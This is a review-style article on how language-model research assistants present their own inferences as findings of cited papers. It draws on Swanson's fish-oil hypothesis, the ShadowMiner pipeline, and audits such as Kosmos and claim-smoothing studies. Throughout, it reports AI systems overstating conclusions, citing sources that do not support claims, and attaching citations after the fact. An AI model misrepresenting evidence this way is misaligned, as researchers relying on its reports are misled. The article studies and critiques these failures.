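# Unsupported inferential steps in hypotheses that language models draw from retrieved literature

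## What it means for a hypothesis to go beyond its sources

A scientific hypothesis is a tentative explanation or prediction that observation can test and possibly refute. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the philosopher Karl Popper. Researchers have always drawn some of their hypotheses from reading, but the literature has long been too large for any one person to read. They now use language models for part of the reading and conjecturing. These programs learn to write text from very large collections of it, so they can summarise papers, answer questions about them and propose ideas.

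A hypothesis has to contain something that its sources do not, or it would only be a summary. Getting from the papers' findings to the hypothesis therefore requires an inference. This becomes a problem when a language model makes the inference itself but presents it as something the cited papers established. A reader who checks the citations may find them all accurate and still believe a claim for which nobody has evidence.

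### From a question to a cited hypothesis

Suppose a researcher asks a literature assistant what might slow a certain disease. The assistant uses the question to search a database of papers and retrieves passages, often abstracts, that seem relevant. It gives the passages and the question to a language model, which writes a hypothesis, a few sentences of reasoning, and citations to the papers. Giving a language model retrieved passages to use as it writes is called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

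Several well-known systems for proposing hypotheses, including ResearchAgent and SciMON, work in roughly this way, according to *HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025). Alkan and colleagues also describe variants that train a model further on the papers of one field, use a database of known relations between things such as genes and diseases, or have several models act as scientist and critic to one another.

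A model can go beyond the papers it retrieves, and citing a paper doesn't guarantee that it supports what the model wrote. Vasu and colleagues note that scientists sometimes cite a paper because it supports their claim and sometimes only because it covers the same area. They contrast three ways of generating a hypothesis. A model working alone produces one with no grounding in the literature. A model with a chain of related papers can cite them all without making a coherent argument. Their own system tries to build on papers that each depend on, or were inspired by, the one before. The chain of related papers is probably the most misleading for a reader, because on the page it looks just like an argument.

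### Premises and the step that joins them

A few terms make it possible to say exactly what has gone wrong in such a case.

A *premise* is a finding, taken from a source, on which a hypothesis rests. Papers also contain their authors' guesses, which are not findings. If a paper's authors suggest in their discussion that a protein drives a disease, their suggestion is poor evidence that it does.

A *bridging step* is the inference that leads from the premises to something none of them states.

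A claim is *grounded* when the identified evidence supports it, whether or not the claim is true. Evidence is identified when the reader can go to a particular passage and compare it with the claim.

*Entailment* is the strictest form of support. Evidence entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the evidence is true. A trial's report that 32 patients took part entails that more than 30 did, but it does not entail that the treatment will help another patient, however well those 32 did. An entailed claim adds nothing to what the evidence already implies, so requiring sources to entail hypotheses would rule out hypotheses altogether. Support weaker than entailment comes in many degrees.

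An *ungrounded extrapolation* is a bridging step that a person or model presents as supported by the evidence when it is not.

The findings a hypothesis draws on and the steps that connect them need to be checked separately. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindLink* that grounding each finding in its source does not by itself establish the proposed connection between them.

### Swanson and the fish oil

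The classic example of a bridging step predates language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers spasm and the fingers turn white. He had done no experiment, but he had read two groups of articles. In one group, 25 articles dealt with certain changes that fish oil causes in the blood, and in the other, 34 articles dealt with how similar changes might ease Raynaud's. Citations did not link the two groups, and nobody had yet published the conclusion that they jointly suggest.

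Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, in an essay for the OECD on the research that grew out of this case, describe the inference with three letters. Filled in for fish oil, it runs:

- A affects B: fish oil changes the blood in certain ways.
- B affects C: changes of that kind ease Raynaud's.
- So, perhaps, A affects C: fish oil eases Raynaud's.

The first two lines are the premises, and the bridging step is the inference from them to the third. The premises do not entail the conclusion. Fish oil might change the blood in the right direction but too little to matter, have another effect that cancels the benefit, or help only some patients.

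In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) wrote that two sets of articles together implied that fish oil "might benefit Raynaud patients, a hypothesis not previously proposed". His wording makes clear that none of the articles had already shown fish oil to help these patients.

It was prompted by a clinical trial at Albany Medical College, whose first results had appeared in 1988 and which Swanson took as support for his method. The full report is *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). The investigators randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, then exposed them to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 46 after six weeks. The benefit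 was clearest in primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs on its own. Eleven of these patients on fish oil had an attack in the first test, and five of them did not have one at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. In secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness, the investigators concluded that fish oil did not delay attacks.

This result was encouraging for Swanson's hypothesis, but it was narrower than the hypothesis, and the groups of eleven and nine patients were small. The investigators also measured only the final outcomes, which were attacks, blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers, so a good result would not show whether fish oil worked through the changes in the blood that Swanson had pointed to.

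Later work has not settled whether fish oil helps Raynaud's. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate trials), covered twenty randomised trials of alternative treatments, three of them on essential fatty acids, and found no significant difference for any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were of poor quality and older than 1990, so this is only weak evidence against fish oil. The European recommendations on Raynaud's, *ESVM guidelines* (Belch, Carlizza and colleagues, 2017), do not discuss fish oil. They advise calcium channel blockers, which widen blood vessels, as the first drug to try when changes in habits are not enough. *Modern Approaches to Raynaud's Phenomenon* (Madura, Gawin and colleagues, 2026) describes omega-3 fatty acids, the active ingredients of fish oil,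 as biologically plausible but without high-quality clinical evidence.

After forty years the conjecture remains unproven, though one small trial supports it for some patients. It was still useful, because it gave doctors a specific claim to test and founded the field of literature-based discovery. Smalheiser and colleagues counted roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by researchers in that field, and experiments have confirmed some of them.

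### Grounded, true and new

People can judge a hypothesis on whether it is grounded, whether it is true, and whether it is new. The answers can differ for the same claim, but people easily confuse the three questions.

A claim can be true even when its cited source doesn't support it. For example, an assistant might write that calcium channel blockers are the recommended first drug for Raynaud's and cite the 1989 fish-oil trial. Belch and colleagues confirm the claim, but the trial compared fish oil with olive oil, so it provides no evidence for the claim. A reader who knows the field will probably accept the sentence because it is correct, without learning whether the assistant's other citations support their claims. This citation is easy to fix because a better source exists.

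A claim can also be well grounded and false. For example, a laboratory might mix up its bottles and publish, in good faith, that a supplement warms the fingers, when its patients had swallowed something else. An assistant that accurately reports the result and cites the paper has made a grounded claim that is false. Checking the claim against the paper would not reveal the error, because the paper contains the same error.

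Fish oil itself is a milder case. The 1988 report, in the passage Swanson quoted, described a possible benefit for "patients with Raynaud's" without distinguishing the two forms. Anyone who repeated that in 1988 was faithful to the source, but the full results a year later limited the benefit to primary Raynaud's.

Newness is a separate property, which depends on whether anyone has put the claim forward before and not on the evidence for it. Swanson's proposal was new in 1986 but would not be if an assistant made it today, although the evidence for it is, if anything, slightly better now.

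Smalheiser and colleagues argue that the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. For example, if the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may well help too. That guess is quite likely to be right because it stays close to what is already known, and for the same reason it would surprise nobody in the field. An assistant's most striking proposal therefore deserves more checking than its dull ones, and a high novelty score is no reason to believe it.

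### Where the fault lies

Every hypothesis goes beyond its sources, so a bad one must be bad because it lacks support or because it doesn't disclose what it adds to its sources. An ungrounded extrapolation has both faults.

Swanson's case shows how much depends on disclosure. If he had written that the medical literature *shows* that fish oil relieves Raynaud's, the sentence would have been an ungrounded extrapolation, even though his premises and reasoning would have been the same. The favourable trial result in 1989 would not have changed this, because it could not add evidence to the articles Swanson was drawing on in 1986.

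An assistant that labels a hypothesis "this is speculative" still needs to support it. The number of possible A–B–C links in the literature is astronomical, as Smalheiser and colleagues point out, and a program could list them indefinitely, marking each one as a guess. The label would keep readers from being misled, but only the support could give them a reason to spend a year in the laboratory on one guess rather than another. Swanson's conjecture deserved a trial because dozens of articles supported its two premises.

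The opposite mistake is to discard everything when the bridging step turns out to be unproved. Wei and colleagues also warn against this, because the findings that the step was meant to connect may be sound, and they remain useful while the connection is unsettled.

### An example to follow through

The following case is invented, including compound X, protein P and the three papers. Its outline comes from a schematic example by Wei and colleagues.

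A researcher asks a literature assistant for possible treatments for a disease. The assistant finds three papers and takes one finding from each:

- Premise 1: Compound X lowers the amount of protein P in cultured cells, that is, in cells growing in a dish.
- Premise 2: Patients who have more of protein P are sicker.
- Premise 3: Blocking protein P helps mice with the disease, under one particular experimental condition.

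The assistant cites all three papers, describes each finding correctly, and concludes: "The literature supports compound X as a treatment for this disease."

To get from the three premises to that conclusion, a reader has to accept two further claims, which none of the papers contains and which the assistant has not written down:

- Bridging claim 1: Compound X lowers protein P in patients.
- Bridging claim 2: Lowering protein P in patients helps them.

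## How research assistants come to write unsupported steps

The assistant in the compound X example needed two bridging claims and wrote down neither. A program can leave out such claims because of how it handles papers, even if nobody instructed it to. ShadowMiner, a Korean company's system, takes in AI papers and proposes research problems and hypotheses. It is a good case to study because Choi (2026), in *ShadowMiner v1*, describes each of its nine stages and admits what did not work.

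### What ShadowMiner does with a paper

For each topic, ShadowMiner gathers up to 40 papers and ranks them mostly by relevance, with a small bonus for frequently cited papers. It sends the top 30 to a language model, but only the first 12,000 characters of each. That is roughly 2,000 words, enough for the abstract, the introduction and perhaps the start of the methods. Authors tend to put exceptions, failed variants and limitations near the end. The limitations section of Choi's own report, for example, begins far beyond the cut-off, so ShadowMiner would miss it.

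The model turns the text into *triples* of the form concept–relation–concept. One of Choi's examples is "Chain-of-Thought, evaluated-on, GSM8K", which records that someone tested a prompting technique on a set of school maths problems. ShadowMiner accepts six types of concept, such as method, dataset and problem, and eight relations, such as "uses", "improves" and "limited-by". It discards everything else. It also records the sentence each triple came from, but a triple like "method A improves task B" omits the size of the improvement and the settings in which it held.

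The next two stages merge different names for the same thing, so that facts from several papers attach to one concept. Otherwise, papers that use different names would look unconnected. Because a language model decides the close cases, these stages can also merge two things that differ slightly.

ShadowMiner then searches the graph of triples for gaps, using fixed rules rather than a language model. It writes each gap as one line of text and puts these lines into the prompt for the hypotheses, together with triples and the 20 limitations that authors mention most often. Because this prompt doesn't include the papers' own text, the model that writes the hypotheses cannot detect that a finding came with a condition unless the condition was kept in a triple.

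Choi lists four parts of each hypothesis, which are a prediction, an expected result, a method of verification and citations. The list does not include the inference from the triples to the prediction, so a claim linking the two has no obvious place to appear. In the last three stages, the system searches for similar published work, a panel of three models scores the hypothesis, and a model checks whether the cited documents support it. Choi warns that the cited documents may still not support the claim, and did not investigate how reliable the last check is.

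### Why a gap is not evidence

ShadowMiner uses four rules to find gaps. One identifies limitations that several methods or tasks share and that no method is claimed to solve. The other three identify something that one method lacks but similar methods have. Choi adapted one of these three, "ABC transfer", from Swanson's reasoning about fish oil. It groups methods that use the same dataset and reports a gap when at least two of them address a task that another in the group does not.

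Suppose the dataset is a collection of chest X-rays. Methods 2 and 3 use it and write radiology reports. Method 1 uses it to detect pneumonia, and no triple connects Method 1 with report writing. ShadowMiner would then add a line to the prompt to the effect that Method 1 uses these X-rays but does not address report writing, although two other methods do.

There are many possible reasons why the triple is missing:

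- A paper outside the collection already reports the experiment. Choi acknowledges this possibility, and the later search for similar work exists partly to catch it.
- A paper in the collection reports it, but after the first 12,000 characters.
- The model that extracted the triples overlooked it, or the paper used a name that the merging stages failed to match.
- Somebody tried it, it failed, and they never published.
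- Method 1 can only output "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", so it cannot write a report.
- Nobody has thought of it.

Even if nobody has thought of it, the researcher has only an open question, because the graph contains no evidence about whether Method 1 would write good reports.

The word "support" makes this easy to miss. ShadowMiner calls the number of other methods behind a gap the gap's "support", and lists the gaps with the most support first. In the X-ray example, the support is two. These two methods support the statement that other methods do the task, but they are at most the start of an argument from analogy about Method 1. The strength of the analogy depends on how similar the methods are, and using the same X-rays does not make them similar.

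Swanson had much better grounds for his hypothesis, because his two premises were about effects. If both hold in the same patients, there is at least a route by which fish oil could help. The relation "uses the same dataset as" provides no such route. This may be why the share of hypotheses that matched later papers did not change significantly when Choi removed the gap lines from the prompt.

### Causes that experiments have demonstrated

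ShadowMiner's design shows where information disappears. Experiments have examined what language models do when information is missing, but the models were given ordinary questions with checkable answers instead of hypotheses.

A model answers partly from the retrieved passages and partly from its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training. When the passages leave something out, the model can supply it from training, and the text it writes doesn't show where it did so.

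Early evidence came from *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024). Stolfo gave models from four families questions along with relevant passages, then used a program to check every sentence of their responses against the passages and documents from the models' training data. Even in responses that contained a correct answer, nearly half of the sentences from Pythia 12B, a small open model, were supported by neither source. For Falcon 180B, the largest model in the study, the share was about a quarter.

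These models are now old, and the search for supporting documents was limited. Stolfo retrieved only the five closest training documents for each sentence, and for two of the model families searched a substitute for the real training data. A sentence without support may therefore come from a training document that the search missed, or the model may have made it up. The study still shows that a correct answer can appear among unsupported sentences, so a reader who recognises the answer as correct should still check the rest.

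Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested gap-filling more directly, using three-part questions with reference material that covered only some of the parts. Mohammadi designed the material to lead the models into a bad inference. In one case it covered the duty to pay Britain's health surcharge and the equal entitlement of family members, but not what the payment buys. A model could fill that gap with a bridging step, concluding that payment makes healthcare free for the whole family.

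When not told to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Both also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts it did cover. When Mohammadi added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to admit when the material did not cover something, the rates on the uncovered parts fell to 0% and 6%.

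Most of what remained was wording stronger than the material. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" on an English test became "the score needed is 6.5". The study was a pilot with two small models and 30 cases by one author. One of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, also did the scoring. When Mohammadi switched to a stricter scorer, all of these rates went up.

The gap-filling in this experiment thus depended largely on the instructions, which is encouraging. But a research assistant that strictly obeyed the same instruction could not propose a hypothesis, because a hypothesis has to go beyond its material. A narrower instruction seems more promising, such as to take premises only from the passages and mark everything else as an addition, but Mohammadi did not test this.

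Models also sometimes form a claim first and then attach a citation to it, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls *post-rationalization*. The paper distinguishes correctness from faithfulness, which people often confuse. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model can answer "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital purely from training, then look for a passage that mentions Berlin. The citation is correct but unfaithful if the passage names Berlin as the capital, and incorrect as well if the passage is about Berlin's nightlife.

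In one experiment, researchers took short phrases from an answer by the model Command R+, pasted them into other documents, and asked the model the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, and in 57% when it was a document the model had judged relevant but had not cited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and also measured how often the model cites the unaltered document, which the original test had not done. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

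The citation followed the pasted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a fourth set based on web text. Without the pasted words, the rate was zero. These rates are well below 57%, but they don't establish that the problem has shrunk, because the models, the pasted phrases and the way of counting all differ.

Khan and Bhuyan also concede that, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it might simply be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. Under either explanation, though, a model can cite a passage for its matching words when the passage as a whole has little to do with the claim.

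For someone judging a hypothesis, correctness matters more than faithfulness. A claim that the cited passage supports is grounded, however the model arrived at it. These experiments undermine the assumption that a claim with a citation came from the cited source. ShadowMiner's design seems to encourage citations added after the fact, because most of its gap lines name no papers, so the model has to look for evidence of a gap it has already read about.

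### Causes that are still conjecture

The remaining causes are plausible, and the literature contains examples of them or arguments for them, but no one knows how often each one produces an unsupported step in a hypothesis.

One cause is the loss of *study context*, the conditions under which a finding was obtained, such as species, dose, population and design. For example, a study might find that compound X lowers protein P in cultured cells. If this is shortened to "compound X lowers protein P", as it would be in a plain triple, the claim that X lowers P in patients looks like part of the premise. The shortening makes the premise vague and also hides that the argument needs a bridging claim, so a reader who checks the shortened premise against its citation may well accept it.

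Some knowledge graphs record the conditions under which a relation holds. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) uses its extraction prompt to store conditions such as "in the liver" or "during pregnancy" with each relation, and *Data Overdose?* (2025) adds a fourth field for context to medical triples. Many results in climate science also hold only for one region, period or experiment. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) describes a program that deletes any statement whose condition the graph's vocabulary cannot express. The graph loses some correct statements this way, but it does not present them as unconditional.

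Wei and colleagues illustrate the error with a conclusion that extends beyond the patients and treatment in its source. They say they did not choose their cases to estimate how often such errors occur.

In a related error, research assistants chain findings that hold under different conditions. The three premises about compound X come from cells, patients and mice. Each could be true in its own setting and the chain could still fail, for instance because the dose that works in a dish would poison a person.

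The premise about patients has a further weakness, since it is only a correlation. Sicker patients may have more of protein P because the disease raises it, in which case lowering P would do nothing for them. Nor can one safely chain correlations with each other. On the usual scale, 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Suppose that A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B and C. The lowest correlation between A and C that is mathematically possible is then

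0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

So A and C may be uncorrelated even though each has a fairly strong correlation with B. This calculation assumes that all the measurements come from the same group of people. If the two correlations come from different populations, even this weak limit on the correlation between A and C no longer applies.

Wei and colleagues forbid their model from inferring a cause by chaining correlations. They presumably saw a need for the rule but do not report how often models make this inference without it.

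A model can also mistake an author's proposal for a result. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues record whether each premise originated as an observation from a study, a claim by its authors, or a candidate idea. Under their rule, an author's proposal is evidence only that the author proposed it.

ShadowMiner treats a claimed solution as a real one when it looks for gaps. Its relation "addresses-problem" means that a paper claims to solve a problem. Once a single method has such a triple for a limitation, the rule for unresolved limitations no longer reports that limitation as a gap. The 12,000-character limit probably makes this worse, because authors promote their contribution at the start of a paper and qualify it later.

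The last possible cause is the way developers train and test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests reward confident guesses. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

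They propose to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence that the test announces in advance. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and answering pays only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because under ordinary scoring a guess still pays whenever the search fails to turn up a clear answer.

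The arithmetic is sound, but applying it to research assistants is conjecture. Kalai and colleagues did not study hypotheses, and a missing bridging claim differs somewhat from a missing exam answer. Khan and Bhuyan offer some indirect evidence. They compared their model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the comparison would very probably have revealed an improvement of seven percentage points. This is the expected result if training improves only what it rewards, but the agents had run their own searches in training and could not do so in the test.

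Language models seldom indicate in their wording that they are guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge is a useful warning, but the lack of one is little reason to trust an answer. Some of the questions did not specify what they were about, so a model had to assume something to answer them. Only 27 of the 471 answers to these questions first stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing. A research assistant makes a similar omission in a longer argument when it leaves out the claims that connect its sources to its hypothesis.

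### A checklist of unsupported steps

The checklist below is a synthesis, and none of the works discussed here proposes these six kinds of unsupported step as a set. A single step can be of more than one kind. The examples again use the invented compound X.

- Change of population: "Compound X lowers protein P in cultured cells, so it lowers protein P in patients."
- Correlation read as cause: "Patients with more of protein P are sicker, so protein P makes them sick."
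- Joined chain: "Compound X lowers protein P in cells, and blocking protein P helps mice, so compound X helps mice."
- Proposal read as finding: "The paper shows that protein P drives the disease," when its authors only suggested this in their discussion.
- Gap read as promise: "No study has tried compound X against this disease, which makes it a promising treatment."
- Imported premise: "Since compound X is safe in humans, a trial could start soon," when none of the three papers deals with safety.

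## How often connecting statements turn out wrong or unsupported

Most published error rates for AI research assistants measure problems such as citations that do not support their sentence or summaries that are broader than the paper, not errors in connecting statements. One audit scored connecting statements separately, and they scored much worse than the other statements.

### The Kosmos audit

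Kosmos, a program from Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a research objective supplied by the user. It analyses the data, searches the literature and proposes hypotheses for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers in an average run. It then writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code of an analysis.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. Some statements came from data analysis and some from the literature. The rest, which the paper calls synthesis or interpretation, were about how results connect or what they mean.

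| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total. The counts are inferred from these, and no other whole numbers fit.

Nineteen statements are too few for a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy, based on 11 of 19 correct, runs from about 36% to 77%, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds. The gap in accuracy between synthesis and the other types is less likely to be due to chance. On the inferred counts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if all types were equally accurate (Fisher's exact test). That calculation treats the statements as independent, but statements from the same report may share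 a mistake.

The evaluators did not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited. They redid the data analyses and ran their own literature searches. The 82.1% therefore measures how often the literature statements were true, not how often Kosmos's citations support them.

Synthesis statements were tested differently, at least in the one set of instructions that Mitchener and colleagues published. Evaluators received a summary of the relevant results, had to assume that it was correct, and decided whether the statement was "a logically reasonable inference" from it. This comes close to testing the bridging step itself. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in tests.

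If an evaluator was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it or gave more information and asked again, but ordinary readers of a Kosmos report don't get this help.

### A synthesis statement that failed

One of the rejected statements came from an experiment in which researchers activated neurons that lower a mouse's body temperature. They let one group of mice cool down and kept another warm, and they did not activate the neurons in a control group. Kosmos calculated how much of a common type of fat in the animals' brains contained polyunsaturated fatty acids, which help keep cell membranes fluid in the cold. The share was 31.0% in the cooled mice, 30.0% in the warm ones and 30.6% in the controls.

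Kosmos called this a "modest yet coherent shift". It concluded that the mice were adapting to the cold by changing their membrane composition, which could help preserve membrane function and provide raw material for protective substances.

The evaluator assumed that the numbers were right, as instructed, but still rejected the conclusion. A difference of one percentage point may be too small to preserve anything, and other changes in the membrane could cancel it. Only some polyunsaturated fats supply the protective substances, and Kosmos had not checked whether those were the ones that rose. The evaluator also objected that the controls lay between the other two groups. More than half of the gap between those groups comes from the warm mice being below the controls, which cold does not easily explain.

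Even hedged with "modest" and "could", the conclusion needed at least two connecting claims, one about the size of the effect and one about the kind of fat, and Kosmos had no evidence for either.

The audit labels this statement "refuted", which is misleading. The evaluator wrote that the interpretation could be supported if the right fats were increasing, but that there was not enough information to tell. Under these instructions, evaluators reject a synthesis statement if it does not follow from the results, so a rejected statement may still be true.

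A rejected data statement from the same experiment shows why synthesis is harder to check. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation, but the evaluator redid the analysis, found only a weak one, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values of some mice. An evaluator can't find the fault in the membrane statement this way, because the calculation may be correct.

Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. That fits the membrane case, where the difference between cooled and warm mice was statistically significant. They also say evaluators found its claims too strong. Kosmos dates from November 2025, so these rates are a year old. The company that sells it organised the audit.

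### Conclusions stronger than the cited documents

More recent evidence comes from *deep-research* systems, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for what they call *smoothed* claims. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Smoothed claims include most ungrounded extrapolations, as well as plain overstatements.

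Singha Roy and colleagues use language models at every step. One model picks out a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, a second model searches every document the report cites for support, and a third searches the same documents for limits and contradictions. After sorting this evidence by topic, a model judge scores the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material.

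On the largest of the four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions had such a score, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases, with a score of 4 or 5, made up 2% of conclusions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Gemini Deep Research.

Singha Roy and colleagues describe a pattern called *unsupported composition*, which is the joined chain from the checklist. In one example, a report concluded that combining three techniques for running AI models more efficiently "ensures" that very large models stay fast. The cited documents showed that each technique can help in some settings, but none had tested all three together, and the techniques' drawbacks might add up. Singha Roy and colleagues do not say how common this pattern is compared with the others.

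Their judge may also be too strict. Two people scored 73 of the claims by the same rules, and the first confirmed only 62% of those the judge had flagged as material. If that share held for Opus 5.5, the judge and this person would both flag about a third of its conclusions, compared with the half that the judge flagged. A third is not a corrected rate, because the person might also flag some conclusions that the judge let through.

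The rates also depend heavily on how the system works. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and relied on the search results for the rest, so it could easily miss a qualification further down the page, much as ShadowMiner does when it cuts off a paper. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. The documents alone reduced it to 51%, and the instructions alone to 44%.

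### What experts found when they knew the literature

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used human raters instead of model judges. They gave Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code with Opus 5, and Google's NotebookLM the same 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. Each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Two specialists, both co-authors of the study, then rated the texts without knowing which tool had written which.

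The specialists found the texts largely accurate, with average accuracy ratings from 3.6 to 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Ratings for insight were lower for every tool, though the specialists disagreed about how low. One gave Claude's text 4.2 for insight and the other gave it 2.5.

In the clearest failure, all three tools described the agreement among the articles with more confidence than the articles justified, although the prompt had forbidden them to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". A claim of consensus is a connecting statement because it is about all the articles together and no single citation can establish it.

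One synthesis also described the plume as warm and moist. This description was grounded in several of the articles but false, because the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

The study gives ratings and examples but not how often statements were unsupported. According to the study, accuracy and insight may have diverged because every rule in the prompt penalised unsupported statements and none rewarded a justified interpretation. The safest course was therefore to report findings without connecting them.

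In 20 randomly chosen logs of agents answering health questions, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) also found synthesis failures more often (18 logs) than failures in finding or choosing sources (6 logs). The two overlap, since a badly chosen study often led to a faulty conclusion. "Synthesis failure" seems to cover more than bad inferences, because the proposed remedies include keeping the cautious wording of systematic reviews and leaving out statistics that no source supports.

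### Citations that do not support their sentence

Citation audits say little about the bridging step, but they show how far a reader can trust the premises.

The audit closest to hypothesis generation is in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions. A model judge examined 4,649 citations that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 made to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. A second model judge put the share that did not support the claim at 10.6%. The researchers detected no difference in how often these unsupportive citations appeared in answers that were otherwise well grounded and in answers that were not.

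Other tests have produced much better figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, drawn from users' questions to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The systems, questions and scoring rules differ, so these figures do not show whether citations are getting better or worse.

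### Summaries and answers that overinterpret

A hypothesis can also go wrong before any bridging step, if the assistant broadens a finding when summarising the paper. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped the quantity or group to which a result applied, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation. For example, "Pain fell in 60% of the patients who took the drug" might become "the drug relieves pain".

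Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number rose to 80 when the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies. Results varied widely between models, and the Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of clinical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

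They measured faithfulness to the text and did not assess whether the broader conclusion was warranted. Sometimes a broader conclusion is warranted, since a large, well-run trial can justify saying that a drug works. The study is also old for this field, because the newest models in it were the ones available in March 2025.

Language models also overinterpret sources outside science. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok and asked questions a reporter might ask. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers.

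Most of these errors were interpretations rather than invented facts. In one case, a tool stated a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers as fact. In another, a tool claimed that an article addressed a general audience, without any support in the text. Hagar and colleagues advise reporters to check interpretation and attribution as carefully as names and dates. They tested whether the supplied documents supported the tools' statements. One person did all the marking, and the tools date from July and August 2025.

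### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Study | What it mainly measured | Unit | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchener and colleagues, data and literature | Truth | Statement | 16% |
| Mitchener and colleagues, synthesis | Bridging step | Statement | 42% |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Bridging step and strength of wording | Main conclusion | 27% to 93%, by system |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citation support | Citation | 11% to 16%, without partial support |
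| Peters and Chin-Yee | Faithfulness to one text | Summary | 26% to 73% for the three worst models |
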